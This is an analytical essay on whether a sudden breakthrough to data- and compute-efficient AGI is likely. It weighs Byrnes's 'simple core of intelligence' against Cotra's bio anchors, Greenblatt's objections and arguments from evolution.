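# Whether Costly Evolved Priors Make a Sudden Breakthrough to Efficient AGI Less Likely

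## What is the disagreement about?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Forecasters disagree about both when and how it will arrive. Some expect a long run of modest improvements, while others expect one discovery about learning to quickly open a large gap between a new kind of system and everything before it. Much of this disagreement is about why people become competent on far less data than today's AI models use, and probably with less computation. Evolution shaped nervous systems over hundreds of millions of years, and researchers dispute how much of a child's efficiency comes from the details it built in and how much from a general method of learning that somebody could discover and write down.

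### The gap in data and computation

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting text. Their developers split the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger of two new models on 33 trillion tokens and the smaller on 32 trillion. *Kimi K2* (2025), a paper on another Chinese model, reports 15.5 trillion. Many companies keep the size of their training sets secret, so the published figures have to serve as a guide to the rest, although none of these models was the most capable of its day (DeepSeek puts its own three to six months behind the best).

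Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, extrapolated how many words people take in from recordings of what children hear. A child surrounded by talk hears about a million words a month, and a child in a quieter home perhaps a tenth of that. By age 20, the total is somewhere between 30 million and 400 million words, with the upper figure including a good deal of reading. Educating Silicon's blog post *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) estimates 100 to 200 million. *BabyLM Turns 4* (2026), from the organisers of a yearly competition for training models on little data, takes 100 million words as the ceiling for a "human-sized" amount.

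Dividing DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens by Frank's two bounds gives ratios of about 80,000 and 1.1 million. A token is usually a bit shorter than a word, so the ratios in words are slightly lower. In 2023 Frank put the gap at three to five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. The gap has grown since then because developers now use more text, and this growth doesn't show whether their models have become worse at learning from it.

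The ratio is a poor measure of learning ability for other reasons too. It compares only inputs, though the resulting abilities also differ. A 2026 model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions across more fields than any one person has studied. The word count also leaves out most of what a child experiences. Frank offers evolution as one explanation of the gap. Others he gives are the sights, sounds and textures that give children's words their meaning, and the adults who talk with children in simplified sentences about whatever is in front of them. Counting bytes of sensory input instead of words would make the gap much smaller and might reverse it. Frank still expects a gap in language input to survive fairer tests, since adults pass most of the evaluations set for LLMs after hearing a tiny fraction of the text. Even a child at the bottom of his range can learn the rules of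 a new board game at school.

Computation is harder to compare. It is measured here in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match what the brain does, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. One of his methods, which counts the signals passing between neurons, gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The range is this wide because nobody knows which of the brain's physical processes matter for thinking.

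A commenter in the discussion of *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* suggested converting these rates to a lifetime total by multiplying them by a billion seconds, or about 31 years. Carlsmith's central figure then becomes 10²⁴ FLOP, and his neuron-signalling range becomes 10²² to 10²⁶. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 500 times the central human figure, with a range from 5 to 50,000 times. If the brain needed 10²¹ FLOP/s, a lifetime would take 10³⁰ FLOP, or 2,000 times as much computation as Grok 4's training. The machine figures are also uncertain, because Epoch AI infers the computation from benchmark scores when developers disclose too little, and larger undisclosed runs may exist.

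This comparison sometimes uses a different number, the "human lifetime" median of 10²⁷ FLOP from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI timelines, which *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* summarises. Cotra allowed for machines being less efficient than biological systems, so her figure is a guess about what engineers would need and is well above most estimates of what a brain uses.

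### What the terms mean

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience. Someone who passes a driving test after twenty lessons is more sample-efficient than someone who needs sixty. Compute efficiency is how much capability a learner gains from a given amount of computation. If two students read a chapter once and get the same mark, but one thought about it for ten minutes and the other for an entire evening, they are equally sample-efficient, but the first is more compute-efficient if we count thinking time as computation. A learner can often get more from a small amount of data by going over it many times, which uses more computation, so whatever explains the data gap need not explain the computation gap.

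A prior is anything a learner has before its own experience begins that favours some conclusions over others. It can be structure, learning rules, built-in goals or the starting weights (adjustable numbers) of a neural network. A foal walks within hours of birth, too soon to have learned by trial and error, so most of that skill is prior. People use the word for very different things and so misunderstand each other. In one forum exchange, *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, a participant described evolution as supplying a "foundational model" that each person's experience then fine-tunes. Another objected that two untrained networks with different wiring will become very different models when given the same data. Both inherited wiring and inherited knowledge count as priors here.

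For language, at least, much of what people inherit seems to be a way of learning. The essay *AI Learning Efficiency* points out that genes do not vary with the language a family speaks, so children can hardly inherit vocabulary. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, likewise attributes children's advantage to how they learn from what they hear. This does not settle the central dispute, because the inherited way of learning could be simple or intricate.

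An outer search is a process that finds a learner, and inner learning is what that learner does with its own experience. Shepherds carried out an outer search when they chose, over generations, which dogs would have puppies. Each young sheepdog then does inner learning when it learns its own shepherd's whistles. In humans, evolution was the outer search that produced the brain, and childhood is mostly inner learning.

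Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A discontinuity is a sudden jump in capability equal to several years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if road repairs had been cutting the drive to the next town by a minute a year, a new bridge that cut it by twenty minutes overnight would be a discontinuity. A takeoff can be quick without a discontinuity, since many small improvements may follow each other closely.

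### The two accounts

On the compact-algorithm account, the brain's efficiency comes mainly from a short, general learning algorithm that people could discover and write down. Steven Byrnes, who writes about brain-like AI, gives a strong brief version in *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that the human cortex is more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings, and that the design of the whole brain has to fit in a rather small genome. Evolution also had little time to change the brain after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with the same, unmodified brain went on to invent farming, science and rockets, for which life on the savannah offered no direct preparation. This range suggests that the design is general, and Byrnes calls what lies behind it a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". Researchers have not found this core, but the brain shows that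 something of the kind exists, and if Byrnes is right that it is simple, one insight might be enough to find it.

On the costly-prior account, the brain's efficiency depends on many inherited details that evolution found through a very large search. A child can learn language from a hundred million words because most of that search was finished before the child was born. Animals varied slightly in their wiring, learning rules and drives, and the combinations that quickly learned the right things from the world spread. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* describes a lifetime of learning, on this view, as a small "refinement" of a newborn brain that already embodies nearly all of the computation. Cotra's median estimate for evolution's share is 10⁴¹ FLOP, fourteen orders of magnitude above her figure for a lifetime. Comparing a child with an untrained network would therefore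 leave out most of the computation behind the child's abilities. Engineers would have to run large searches of their own or borrow from existing models, and either route could bring gradual improvement.

Mixed positions are possible, and some seem more plausible to me than either pure version, but we don't need to settle that here.

[Correction: the one-sentence paragraph above is garbled and should be deleted. The paragraph below replaces it.]

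Both explanations could be partly right. The cortex might run a short general algorithm that learns efficiently only because older parts of the brain, full of detail that evolution needed a long search to find, steer its attention and supply its goals. Or the algorithm might be short while its settings took a long search to tune. Inherited detail might also explain the gap in data while a better learning rule explains the gap in computation.

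### Four quantities that the debate runs together

Arguments on both sides tend to slide between four things that can vary separately:

- description length, the number of bits needed to write the design down, whatever it cost to find;
- search cost, the trials or computation spent to find the design, however short it is;
- the number of separately useful steps on the way, meaning partial versions that already work better than what came before;
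- the share of the total gain that lies in the largest step.

Someone guessing the ten-digit code to a safe may need up to ten billion guesses, and gets none of the money inside until it opens. If the money is split among ten boxes with one-digit codes, a hundred guesses are enough to open them all, although the codes still have ten digits in total. If each box has a nine-digit code, opening them all again takes up to ten billion guesses, but the guesser gets some of the money each time a box opens.

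| Arrangement | Digits to write down | Guesses at most | Useful steps | Largest step's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe, ten-digit code | 10 | 10 billion | 1 | All |
| Ten boxes, one-digit codes, equal sums | 10 | 100 | 10 | One tenth |
| Ten boxes, nine-digit codes, equal sums | 90 | 10 billion | 10 | One tenth |
| Ten boxes, nine-digit codes, nearly all the money in one | 90 | 10 billion | 10 | Nearly all |

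How suddenly the breakthrough comes depends mainly on the last two columns. Opening the single safe takes as much search as opening the ten nine-digit boxes, but the safe yields everything at once. A short design can also be very hard to find. Byrnes himself remarks that many mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover. So neither the size of the algorithm nor the size of the evolutionary search is enough to determine whether the breakthrough is sudden or gradual. The costly-prior argument for gradualness holds only if the search also yields useful results along the way. The argument for a jump holds only if the core algorithm is of little use until it is nearly complete, or if one piece of it provides most of the benefit.

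Suppose that engineers closed the whole 500-fold gap in computation between Grok 4 and the central estimate for a human lifetime. Efficiency gains multiply, so it is natural to measure each step's share with logarithms: a step that improves efficiency by a factor *f* contributes log *f* / log 500 of the total. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the same step is equivalent to log *f* / log 5 years of that growth. Ten equal steps would each improve efficiency by a factor of about 1.9, equivalent to four and a half months of growth. A single step would be equivalent to nearly four years, a discontinuity by the definition above. If one of ten steps accounted for 80% of the gain, it would still be equivalent to about three years. These figures count only growth in computation. Algorithms also improve, so each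 step would be equivalent to less time if measured against all progress.

Suddenness depends chiefly on the steps, but also on their timing. Ten modest improvements in one month would feel like a jump to anybody watching. But a brilliant idea may need years of engineering before it does anything useful, which would spread out its effect.

### Why the answer matters

If efficiency comes from many separately useful improvements, each one should produce a somewhat better product or test result, and governments and rival companies could see efficient AGI approaching. If most of the gain comes in one step, the last system before it may look unimpressive, and people who extrapolated from that system would get little or no warning.

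The number of actors who could build the system depends more on cost. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a single Anthropic–Amazon data centre at $35 billion, and few organisations can pay that much. Byrnes, by contrast, expects that tens of thousands of actors could train the most powerful systems once the right method is known. His hardware estimates are relatively low. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming computer could run a human-level AGI.

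A long warning and a small number of builders need not go together. If only a giant search could reach a sudden breakthrough, few groups would have the resulting system, but it would still arrive with little notice. A prior that took a lot of compute to find may also be easy to copy, which would let more groups build on it. For example, DeepSeek publishes the weights of its V4 models, so anyone who finds a way to build on them starts from the results of a 33-trillion-token training run without having paid for it.

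## Why might one insight produce a sudden jump?

Before LLMs, many people who worried about AGI pictured a small team stumbling on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky defended that picture in 2008, in a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights might be enough to build a machine that could improve its own design. Each improvement would speed up the next until, perhaps within weeks, the machine was more capable than the rest of the world. Hanson thought competence came from a huge stock of separate tools and facts. Many organisations build and trade these, so he didn't expect any one project to get far ahead.

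Yudkowsky's scenario was nicknamed "foom". In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Byrnes complains that most AI safety researchers now treat it as a joke, because they expect LLMs to develop smoothly into whatever comes next. He defends a sudden takeoff on different grounds. He thinks a small group could go from an obscure research project to superintelligence within two years, without the machine having to improve itself. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

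### From the cortex to a gaming computer

Byrnes starts from the claim that LLMs are the wrong kind of algorithm. They can do parts of the work of founding and running a company, but people have to keep stepping in, and he doesn't expect more training or better tools to change that. Humans can manage without such help. For example, a person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot by remote control in a few hours, without anyone running a research project first. So the brain runs an algorithm that can do this.

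Neuroscientists have dozens of competing theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and the simulations built on them are toy models. Byrnes takes this as a sign that the main idea has not been found yet, since anyone with a correct and complete theory could write a program that sees, talks, reasons and starts companies. The brain is proof that such an algorithm exists, but not that it is short. Byrnes relies on the small genome and the uniformity of the cortex to argue that it is.

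He also expects the algorithm to need very little computation, about a thousandth of what developers were using to train LLMs in 2022. His reference point is OpenAI's GPT-4, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts his figure at roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP. Spread over a lifetime of a billion seconds, that is 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. This rate is a fiftieth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, and near the bottom of the range he got by counting signals between neurons.

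Byrnes says that one gaming graphics chip would be enough, though training on it might take many months. He expects researchers to use about ten H100s (Nvidia chips made for data centres) and to finish in a couple of weeks. These figures are roughly consistent. Ten H100s can together perform about 10¹⁶ operations a second at their rated speed, so they would complete 2 × 10²² operations in 23 days. With Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, the same ten chips would need more than three years. The version of the scenario that someone could run in a basement therefore depends on a low estimate for the brain, but a version with a few hundred rented chips doesn't.

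### Thirty person-years

Byrnes estimates that 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate the new algorithm's first impressive result from superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence, has millions of person-years of work in the same gap. Byrnes expects most of the labour to come earlier, while the algorithm still looks irrelevant, and he guesses that the new kind of AI is 5 to 25 years away. But once it does anything that reminds people of AGI, he expects superintelligence within two years. He doesn't rule out a single training run that passes both milestones in the same week.

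Byrnes's main reason to expect a sudden jump is the "simple(ish) core of intelligence." He also contrasts brain-like AI with LLMs, which get most of their ability by imitating text that people wrote. Imitation makes a model useful early because it supplies human knowledge ready-made, but it's unclear how to go much beyond that knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work things out. Byrnes points to children who grew up without a grammatical language and created one together, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, whereas an LLM trained on no grammatical text would not start producing grammar. His model for brain-like AI is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it well past that level takes little more. Byrnes thinks anything that could keep a brain-like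 system from becoming superintelligent would already have kept it from doing useful intellectual work.

The AlphaZero comparison is more convincing for research effort than for computation. In the discussion under *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled Go player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. If training a human-level system takes 2 × 10²² FLOP, 300 times as much is only about a hundredth of Grok 4's training run. But if it takes as much as Grok 4 did, nobody has the chips to multiply that by 300, and the developers have to wait or find a more efficient method. So the estimate of 30 person-years is believable only if Byrnes is also roughly right about computation.

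Byrnes says that once a machine thinks as well as a person, its developers can make it bigger, run it faster and set a million copies to work together. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects a smoother takeoff, objects to this sort of argument. He would say that developers could do all of this earlier, with a machine that isn't yet as capable, and use the extra size and speed to make up for what it lacks. Those easy gains would be gone by the time the algorithm was as good as the brain's.

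Byrnes argues that one insight could produce a sudden jump because he can't think of a problem that would slow progress afterward. A smooth takeoff needs a problem that lets the new AI do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. A missing ingredient that is easy to add wouldn't cause that delay. If engineers did get stuck on details, they could look in the roughly 100,000 papers on how the brain works, which would become much more useful once somebody understood the general plan.

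A person's failure to think of a bottleneck is weak evidence when nobody knows what the algorithm is. Byrnes concedes in a footnote that the bottleneck might be 10,000 small problems instead of one large one. He dismisses this by appealing again to the simple core, so anyone who doubts the simple core has no reason to accept the rest of the argument. LLMs might seem to be a counterexample, since people often credit their progress to a long series of algorithmic improvements. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes replied that this account is somewhat misleading, and that whatever is true in it comes from LLMs' reliance on data and computation, which brain-like AI would not share.

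Self-improvement plays almost no part in this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2014 that we think of the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort and skill that go into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. People who expect a fast takeoff from LLMs usually think that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that AI systems doing AI research will increase optimisation power even faster. Byrnes thinks that recalcitrance will be low, so takeoff could be fast even if optimisation power stays the same. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years without help from the AI they are building. An AI that was good at AI research would shorten the last part of that work, but Byrnes argues that by then it would already be good at nearly everything else.

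### The lifetime anchor

If Byrnes is right about computation, the world already has a large hardware overhang, meaning far more computing power than people would need once they knew the right algorithm. An overhang makes a jump more likely because the discoverers could train a large version straight away and then run thousands of copies, without waiting for new chips.

The size of the overhang depends on how much computation a human-level learner would need. Cotra's 2020 report estimates the computation needed for "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as great as that of the Industrial Revolution, by comparing it with several biological quantities, or "anchors". The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs as a person grows up, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s over 10⁹ seconds, or the same 10²⁴ FLOP as before. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (Byrnes, 2021)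 quotes Cotra's estimate that this much computation cost about $10 million in 2019. Cotra then multiplied the 10²⁴ FLOP by about a thousand to allow for less efficient machines, and discounted the lowest values. Epoch AI's summary of the report gives the final median as 10²⁸ FLOP. Even so, she gave the anchor a weight of only 5%, against 65% for three anchors based on how neural networks scale. Cotra warned when she released the draft that her numbers were still "very much in flux", though her reasons for the low weight don't depend on exact values.

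In 2019 DeepMind used about 10²³ FLOP to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft II*, and plenty of companies could have afforded a few hundred times more. Cotra thought that if that much compute were enough for transformative AI, somebody would probably have built it, which was one reason to think it would take more. Byrnes replied that companies couldn't have built it before someone discovered the right algorithm.

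Cotra also found the anchor hard to reconcile with what was known about neural networks. To train one with so little computation, developers would need a model smaller than her estimate for the brain, and tasks that let it learn from every few seconds of experience. She thought the most valuable abilities probably take much longer to judge, since a flawed business plan, for example, can look fine for months. Byrnes replied that these relationships hold for neural networks, but that he was not talking about neural networks.

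Cotra based the factor of a thousand partly on how much data existing models need and partly on how much less efficiently human inventions use energy than organisms do. Byrnes called the energy comparison double counting. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while he estimated that computer hardware performing Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would draw about 200,000 watts. Carlsmith's figure therefore already includes a ten-thousandfold penalty for using chips, and multiplying by another thousand would bring the total to 200 megawatts. Byrnes thought the factor might even be less than one. For example, thirty neurons might pass a signal round in a loop to produce a steady rhythm, and a programmer could replace all of them with one sine function.

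Byrnes seems right about energy, but that doesn't settle the question of data. Cotra's penalty also covers the possibility that engineers will build a worse learner than the brain, and converting neurons into FLOP doesn't rule that out. Byrnes rules it out by assuming, in his 2021 essay, that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm, that this algorithm is very different from today's neural networks, and that people will eventually understand it. He says he doesn't fully believe these assumptions, and even granting them he claims only that training for under $10 million is "plausible", by which he means a probability above 25%. Cotra had more or less rejected the assumptions. And if some of a child's efficiency comes from inherited detail, engineers who copied only the algorithm would get a system that needs more data than a child does.

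Renting 10²⁴ FLOP has become much cheaper since 2019, and a small company could now pay for it. A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* put the price of 3 × 10²³ FLOP at roughly $200,000 in 2025 and expected it to fall to about $30,000 within five years. At that rate of decline, 10²⁴ FLOP would cost a little under half a million dollars in 2026. A more cautious estimate is $1.4 million, which assumes about 700,000 hours on an H100 running at 40% of its rated speed, at $2 an hour.

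| Training run | FLOP | Cost at the commenter's 2025 price |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess for brain-like AGI | 2 × 10²² | $13,000 |
| Lifetime anchor, without penalty | 10²⁴ | $670,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $330 million |
| Lifetime anchor, times a thousand | 10²⁷ | $670 million |
| Lifetime anchor, Cotra's final median | 10²⁸ | $6.7 billion |

Only the top two rows describe a large overhang. The bottom row is twenty times the computation used to train Grok 4, and developers would reach it in less than two years if training runs kept growing fivefold a year. If an LLM trained with that much computation turned out to be transformative, Cotra's 5% would look too low, but there would be no overhang, since developers would already be using nearly all the computation they could afford. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on her report, says the report was right about the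 importance of scale and that its central forecast of the 2050s now looks too late. That may be a reason to lower estimates of the computation AGI needs, but it's hardly evidence for an undiscovered algorithm, because the progress since 2020 came from scaling up neural networks.

### Why has nobody found it?

Cotra argues that companies would already have built transformative AI if it were cheap. A broader version of this objection is that somebody would have found a far better algorithm if one existed, since companies have spent enormous sums on AI and neuroscientists have studied the cortex for decades.

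Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in lucrative fields. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat that became popular in 2025. He also points out that a $1 million prize hadn't produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and that a proof might still be short. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it.

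These examples show that a simple idea can go unnoticed for a long time, but most don't show that this can happen while thousands of well-paid people are looking for it. Nobody spent billions of dollars on the suitcase problem, for example. The Riemann hypothesis is a closer comparison, since very able people have worked on it for generations, but it's a single yes-or-no question, and a partial proof doesn't earn anyone a profit. Byrnes's other example, the nuclear chain reaction, supports his argument best. Physicists couldn't have produced one much earlier because they didn't yet understand the nucleus, and AI researchers may likewise be missing some piece of theory.

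Nobody has found the algorithm yet, which is evidence against a short algorithm that is easy to find, but much weaker evidence against a short one that is hard to find. A long delay would make the eventual jump larger, because chips keep getting cheaper. An algorithm that needs 10²⁴ FLOP would have required a major corporate project in 2019, but by 2030 it would cost about $100,000, if the commenter's forecast is right.

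### When a short algorithm doesn't produce a jump

Suppose a short algorithm exists. It would produce a jump only if partial versions were of little use and nobody had already got an inefficient version working on a very large number of chips.

If the first working version needed a thousand times the lifetime figure, or 10²⁷ FLOP, training it would cost several hundred million dollars, which a handful of companies could pay. The system would have some remarkable abilities and some poor ones, and other people would hear about it. Researchers would then spend months or years making it cheaper, so it would no longer surprise anybody by the time it ran on a gaming computer. Greenblatt expects roughly this order of events.

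Byrnes expects researchers to fix most of the algorithm's inefficiencies while it is still obscure. That makes sense for researchers with small budgets, who can't run an inefficient version at a large enough scale to do anything interesting. It makes less sense if a toy version shows promise and someone at a large AI company notices, since the company could try it on an existing cluster the same week. A sudden jump is therefore more likely if small versions look hopeless until just before it happens.

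LLMs complicate this because any new approach has to beat them. Byrnes says a new kind of AI will struggle to attract attention or money until it can do things that LLMs can't. A system might improve steadily for ten years, from the level of a mouse to that of a mediocre office worker, without anyone outside the field caring. Its arrival would then surprise the public, but it wouldn't necessarily be a discontinuity. If the new system caught up with LLMs at a modest pace and passed them at the same pace, the best available AI would go on improving gradually. A jump of several years' progress requires the new system to be improving very fast when it overtakes LLMs, so the argument again depends on the 30 person-years.

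Some of the benefits could also arrive early if engineers can add parts of the new algorithm to LLMs. Byrnes doubts that they can. He thinks LLM developers already use the brain's other tricks wherever these help, and that the missing piece is the cortex's own learning algorithm. In the previous section's analogy, he expects one safe to hold nearly all the money, while people who predict a gradual arrival expect the money to be spread across many safes.

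### Byrnes in 2026

*Foom & Doom 1* came out before AI agents could reliably do hours of programming on their own. When an interviewer asked Byrnes in early 2026 whether their progress had surprised him, he said he'd never had a firm view on how far LLMs would get, but would have guessed lower if forced to. He hadn't yet installed a coding agent himself and was going by what other people told him.

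Byrnes had also stopped saying that LLMs would "plateau". Chess programs keep getting better at chess, he said, and LLMs may keep improving at many things while still lacking something that people have. He now described the missing ability as building new knowledge on other new knowledge over months and years. An LLM can hold a new idea in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, but he doesn't think it can absorb a whole new field that way. People invented mathematics and science without teachers, and he doubts that a million LLMs sealed in a data centre for a century could do the same. He still expected a different kind of AI to go from near-obscurity to superintelligence in a year or two, or less.

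Nobody will run the century-long experiment, but he gave a smaller example that someone could try. He guessed that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, he would use it better than Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *Foom & Doom 1* describes a harder test, in which an AI has to start a company and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. He doesn't expect any LLM to manage this.

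Byrnes's surprise at LLM agents is a reason to put somewhat less trust in his sense of what LLMs can't do. The agents' abilities also affect how large a jump a much more efficient algorithm could cause, though they aren't evidence of whether one exists. A discovery that would be a shock if the best AI were a chatbot might amount to only a few months' progress if LLMs already did most of what people do. Byrnes has considered that LLM agents might find the new algorithm themselves, and wrote that he wasn't sure he'd care, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards.

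## Why would costly priors make the arrival gradual?

Byrnes thinks that one missing algorithm accounts for nearly all of the brain's advantage. Someone who puts the advantage down to a long list of inherited details will usually expect a slower and more public arrival, for reasons like these:

1. A machine that learns as efficiently as a person needs many of the details that evolution built into the brain, or substitutes for them.
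2. Finding those details takes a very large search.
3. A search that large needs huge computers, so only a few organisations can run it, and everyone else can see them building.
4. The search turns up useful results long before it is finished, and the organisations put them to work.
5. Capability therefore rises in many small steps.

*General Evolvable Brains*, a post on *Overcoming Bias*, describes a kind of brain that fits the start of this argument. It suggests that general intelligence comes less from any particular mental tool than from having an extremely large set of them, plus some simple ways to search for good combinations. A brain with enough tools could do most tasks in many different ways, so no single tool would be indispensable. Engineers who had found half of them would probably have a machine that did many things, some of them badly, and they could sell it. For example, a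 company might find a built-in sense of balance that lets warehouse robots learn a new job in a week instead of a month, and spend the income on looking for the next tool.

The same kind of brain could also lead to a sudden jump in AI capability. LLMs arguably contain many tools already, and if they lack a simple way to combine them, adding one might make all the tools more useful at once.

A large search doesn't by itself make progress gradual. Most of the dispute is about whether the search would produce partial results that people would want to use.

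### A weaker version on a bigger cluster

In the comments under *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt argues for a gradual arrival without assuming that the brain contains many inherited details. He assumes only that somebody will have a weaker version of a new kind of AI, perhaps combined with an LLM, before anyone has the complete version. The weaker version will probably need an enormous cluster to do anything valuable. So he expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody with far more chips will train a system that can automate large parts of AI research. He thinks this is a much stronger objection to Byrnes than the claim that somebody would already have found the algorithm.

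This also gives him an answer to Byrnes's question about what could hold the new AI back. He imagines a system that needs a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime to match top human experts, though it already outperforms people at some specific tasks. The slow part is getting from there to the brain's efficiency. If a lifetime takes 10²⁴ FLOP, this system would need 10²⁷, which 100,000 H100s running at their rated speed could supply in just under four months. At the brain's efficiency, 100 H100s could do the same job in the same time. If researchers made the algorithm three times more efficient each year, reducing the cluster from 100,000 H100s to 100 would take a little over six years.

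Greenblatt's factor of a thousand is an illustration, and nobody has measured it. The six years could shrink, since a system that automates AI research would speed up work on its own successors. In the meantime, its developers could make up for its inefficiency by using more chips. Greenblatt thinks they could do this quickly if data centres built for LLMs were available, but much more slowly if they had to wait for factories to make more chips.

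Greenblatt doesn't think a simple core would make this work go quickly. He estimates that a 30-page guide could explain much of the core of a modern LLM, yet researchers took many years to get LLMs to where they are. He also suspects that the brain is much more complex than an LLM, even counting only the parts that learn from scratch. Byrnes thinks people overstate the brain's complexity, and he expects that once somebody understands the general plan, they will find any missing tricks in the neuroscience literature. Greenblatt considers that possible but unlikely, particularly before AI systems can do much of the research themselves.

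Byrnes agrees that a weak version comes first. When another commenter suggested that brain-like systems would work badly for a long time, he replied that researchers have been working out the brain's algorithm for decades, and that some are already trying to make it run efficiently on ordinary chips. He thinks this is the period of weak versions, and that hardly anyone notices because LLMs and other existing methods do the same things better and more cheaply.

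So the two disagree about whether the weak version will ever be worth running on a giant cluster. Byrnes offers an analogy from the board game Go, comparing LLMs to the older Go programs and the new kind of AI to DeepMind's AlphaGo and its successors, which overtook them. He calls the analogy imperfect, and it gives his case little support. The older programs already played quite well, and Greenblatt points out that the analogy implies LLMs will automate a substantial share of human work before anything replaces them. The replacement would then pass the best humans over a year or two, using vast computers, which is fast but much more gradual and compute-intensive than the brain in a basement scenario.

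### Does evolution's route matter?

Another commenter in the thread argued that evolution does only local search, making small changes to an existing design and keeping the ones that help. It can't accumulate twenty parts that are useless until they are combined. The commenter concluded that the brain's algorithm must consist of many innovations that were each useful on their own, unless it is so simple that evolution could have found it in about one step. If that is right, engineers who rediscovered only some of the innovations should already have something useful.

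The commenter's figure of 20 ideas is only illustrative. Twenty ideas would easily fit in the genome, and the six or so layers of the cortex seem complicated enough to contain at least six of them. An AI with only some of the twenty might be generally intelligent but extremely expensive to run, or it might be about as capable as an unskilled worker. Each of the remaining ideas could take a lot of thought and experiment to work out. The core of intelligence could therefore be "simple(ish)", as Byrnes says, and still take a long time to complete.

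The argument has several problems. One is that the benefits may be very unequal, as the commenter pointed out in a later edit. Nineteen innovations could each have helped an animal slightly while the twentieth produced most of the total gain.

Engineers also don't have to follow evolution's order. A third participant compared the brain to a steam engine. Inventors developed the modern engine step by step from cruder machines, all of which worked. But if you copy a modern engine piece by piece, the copy may do nothing until you add the last piece. The parts of a brain have had a very long time to adapt to each other, and an early form of memory may have relied on other early parts that no living animal has. Neuroscientists mostly see the finished brain. They could work out some of the order in which its parts evolved by studying animals with simpler brains, such as fish and lizards, although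 these have kept evolving too.

The same participant suggested that rats may already have all the fundamental insights. To get from a rat to a human, evolution needed genes that grew extra blood vessels to supply a bigger brain and genes that protected it from cancer, whereas a programmer can make a model bigger by changing one number and buying more chips. Many of evolution's steps may therefore have no equivalent in engineering, and counting them would make the engineers' path look longer and smoother than it is.

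Byrnes replied that none of this affects his claim. He accepts that a brain-like system may work worse before it works better. By "impressive" he means things like helping with AI research or opening up huge new markets, in ways that LLMs can't. He thinks many parts of the brain are essential for that, so a system without them would stay below the threshold. The commenter then asked why there should be a lot of work before the threshold and very little after it, instead of a lot on both sides.

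How evolution works can't settle whether AGI would arrive gradually. Each evolutionary step had to be good for the animal, or at least not too harmful, since neutral changes can spread by chance, but it didn't have to be useful to a customer. A change that helped a fish escape predators 1% more often could spread through the population, but nobody would pay for a machine with the same improvement. Because evolution searches locally, it is very unlikely that the brain needed all twenty innovations before it could do anything. However, a machine might first become impressive with the sixth innovation, leaving fourteen to find, or with the nineteenth, leaving only one.

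### Twenty innovations and a thousandfold gain

If the commenter's 20 innovations together close Greenblatt's thousandfold gap, how gradual the progress is depends on the size of the largest one. If all 20 improve efficiency by the same factor, each contributes a factor of 1000^(1/20), or about 1.41. If efficiency was previously improving threefold a year, each innovation is worth log 1.41 / log 3 = 0.31 years of progress, or nearly four months. But if one innovation improves efficiency 100-fold and the other 19 share the remaining factor of ten equally, the largest is worth log 100 / log 3, or more than four years of progress at once, and each of the others is worth less than six weeks.

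Real gains are unlikely to be equal, but ordinary unevenness isn't enough to produce a step of that size. If the logarithm of the thousandfold gain is treated as a stick and broken at random into 20 pieces, the longest piece will on average be 18% of the stick, which corresponds to a 3.5-fold gain and a little over a year of progress. A 100-fold gain takes up two thirds of the stick, and the chance that random breaks leave a piece at least that long is about one in 58 million. Nobody knows that innovations divide up in this way, but anyone who expects a jump needs some reason, such as Byrnes's simple core, to think that one innovation is very different from the rest.

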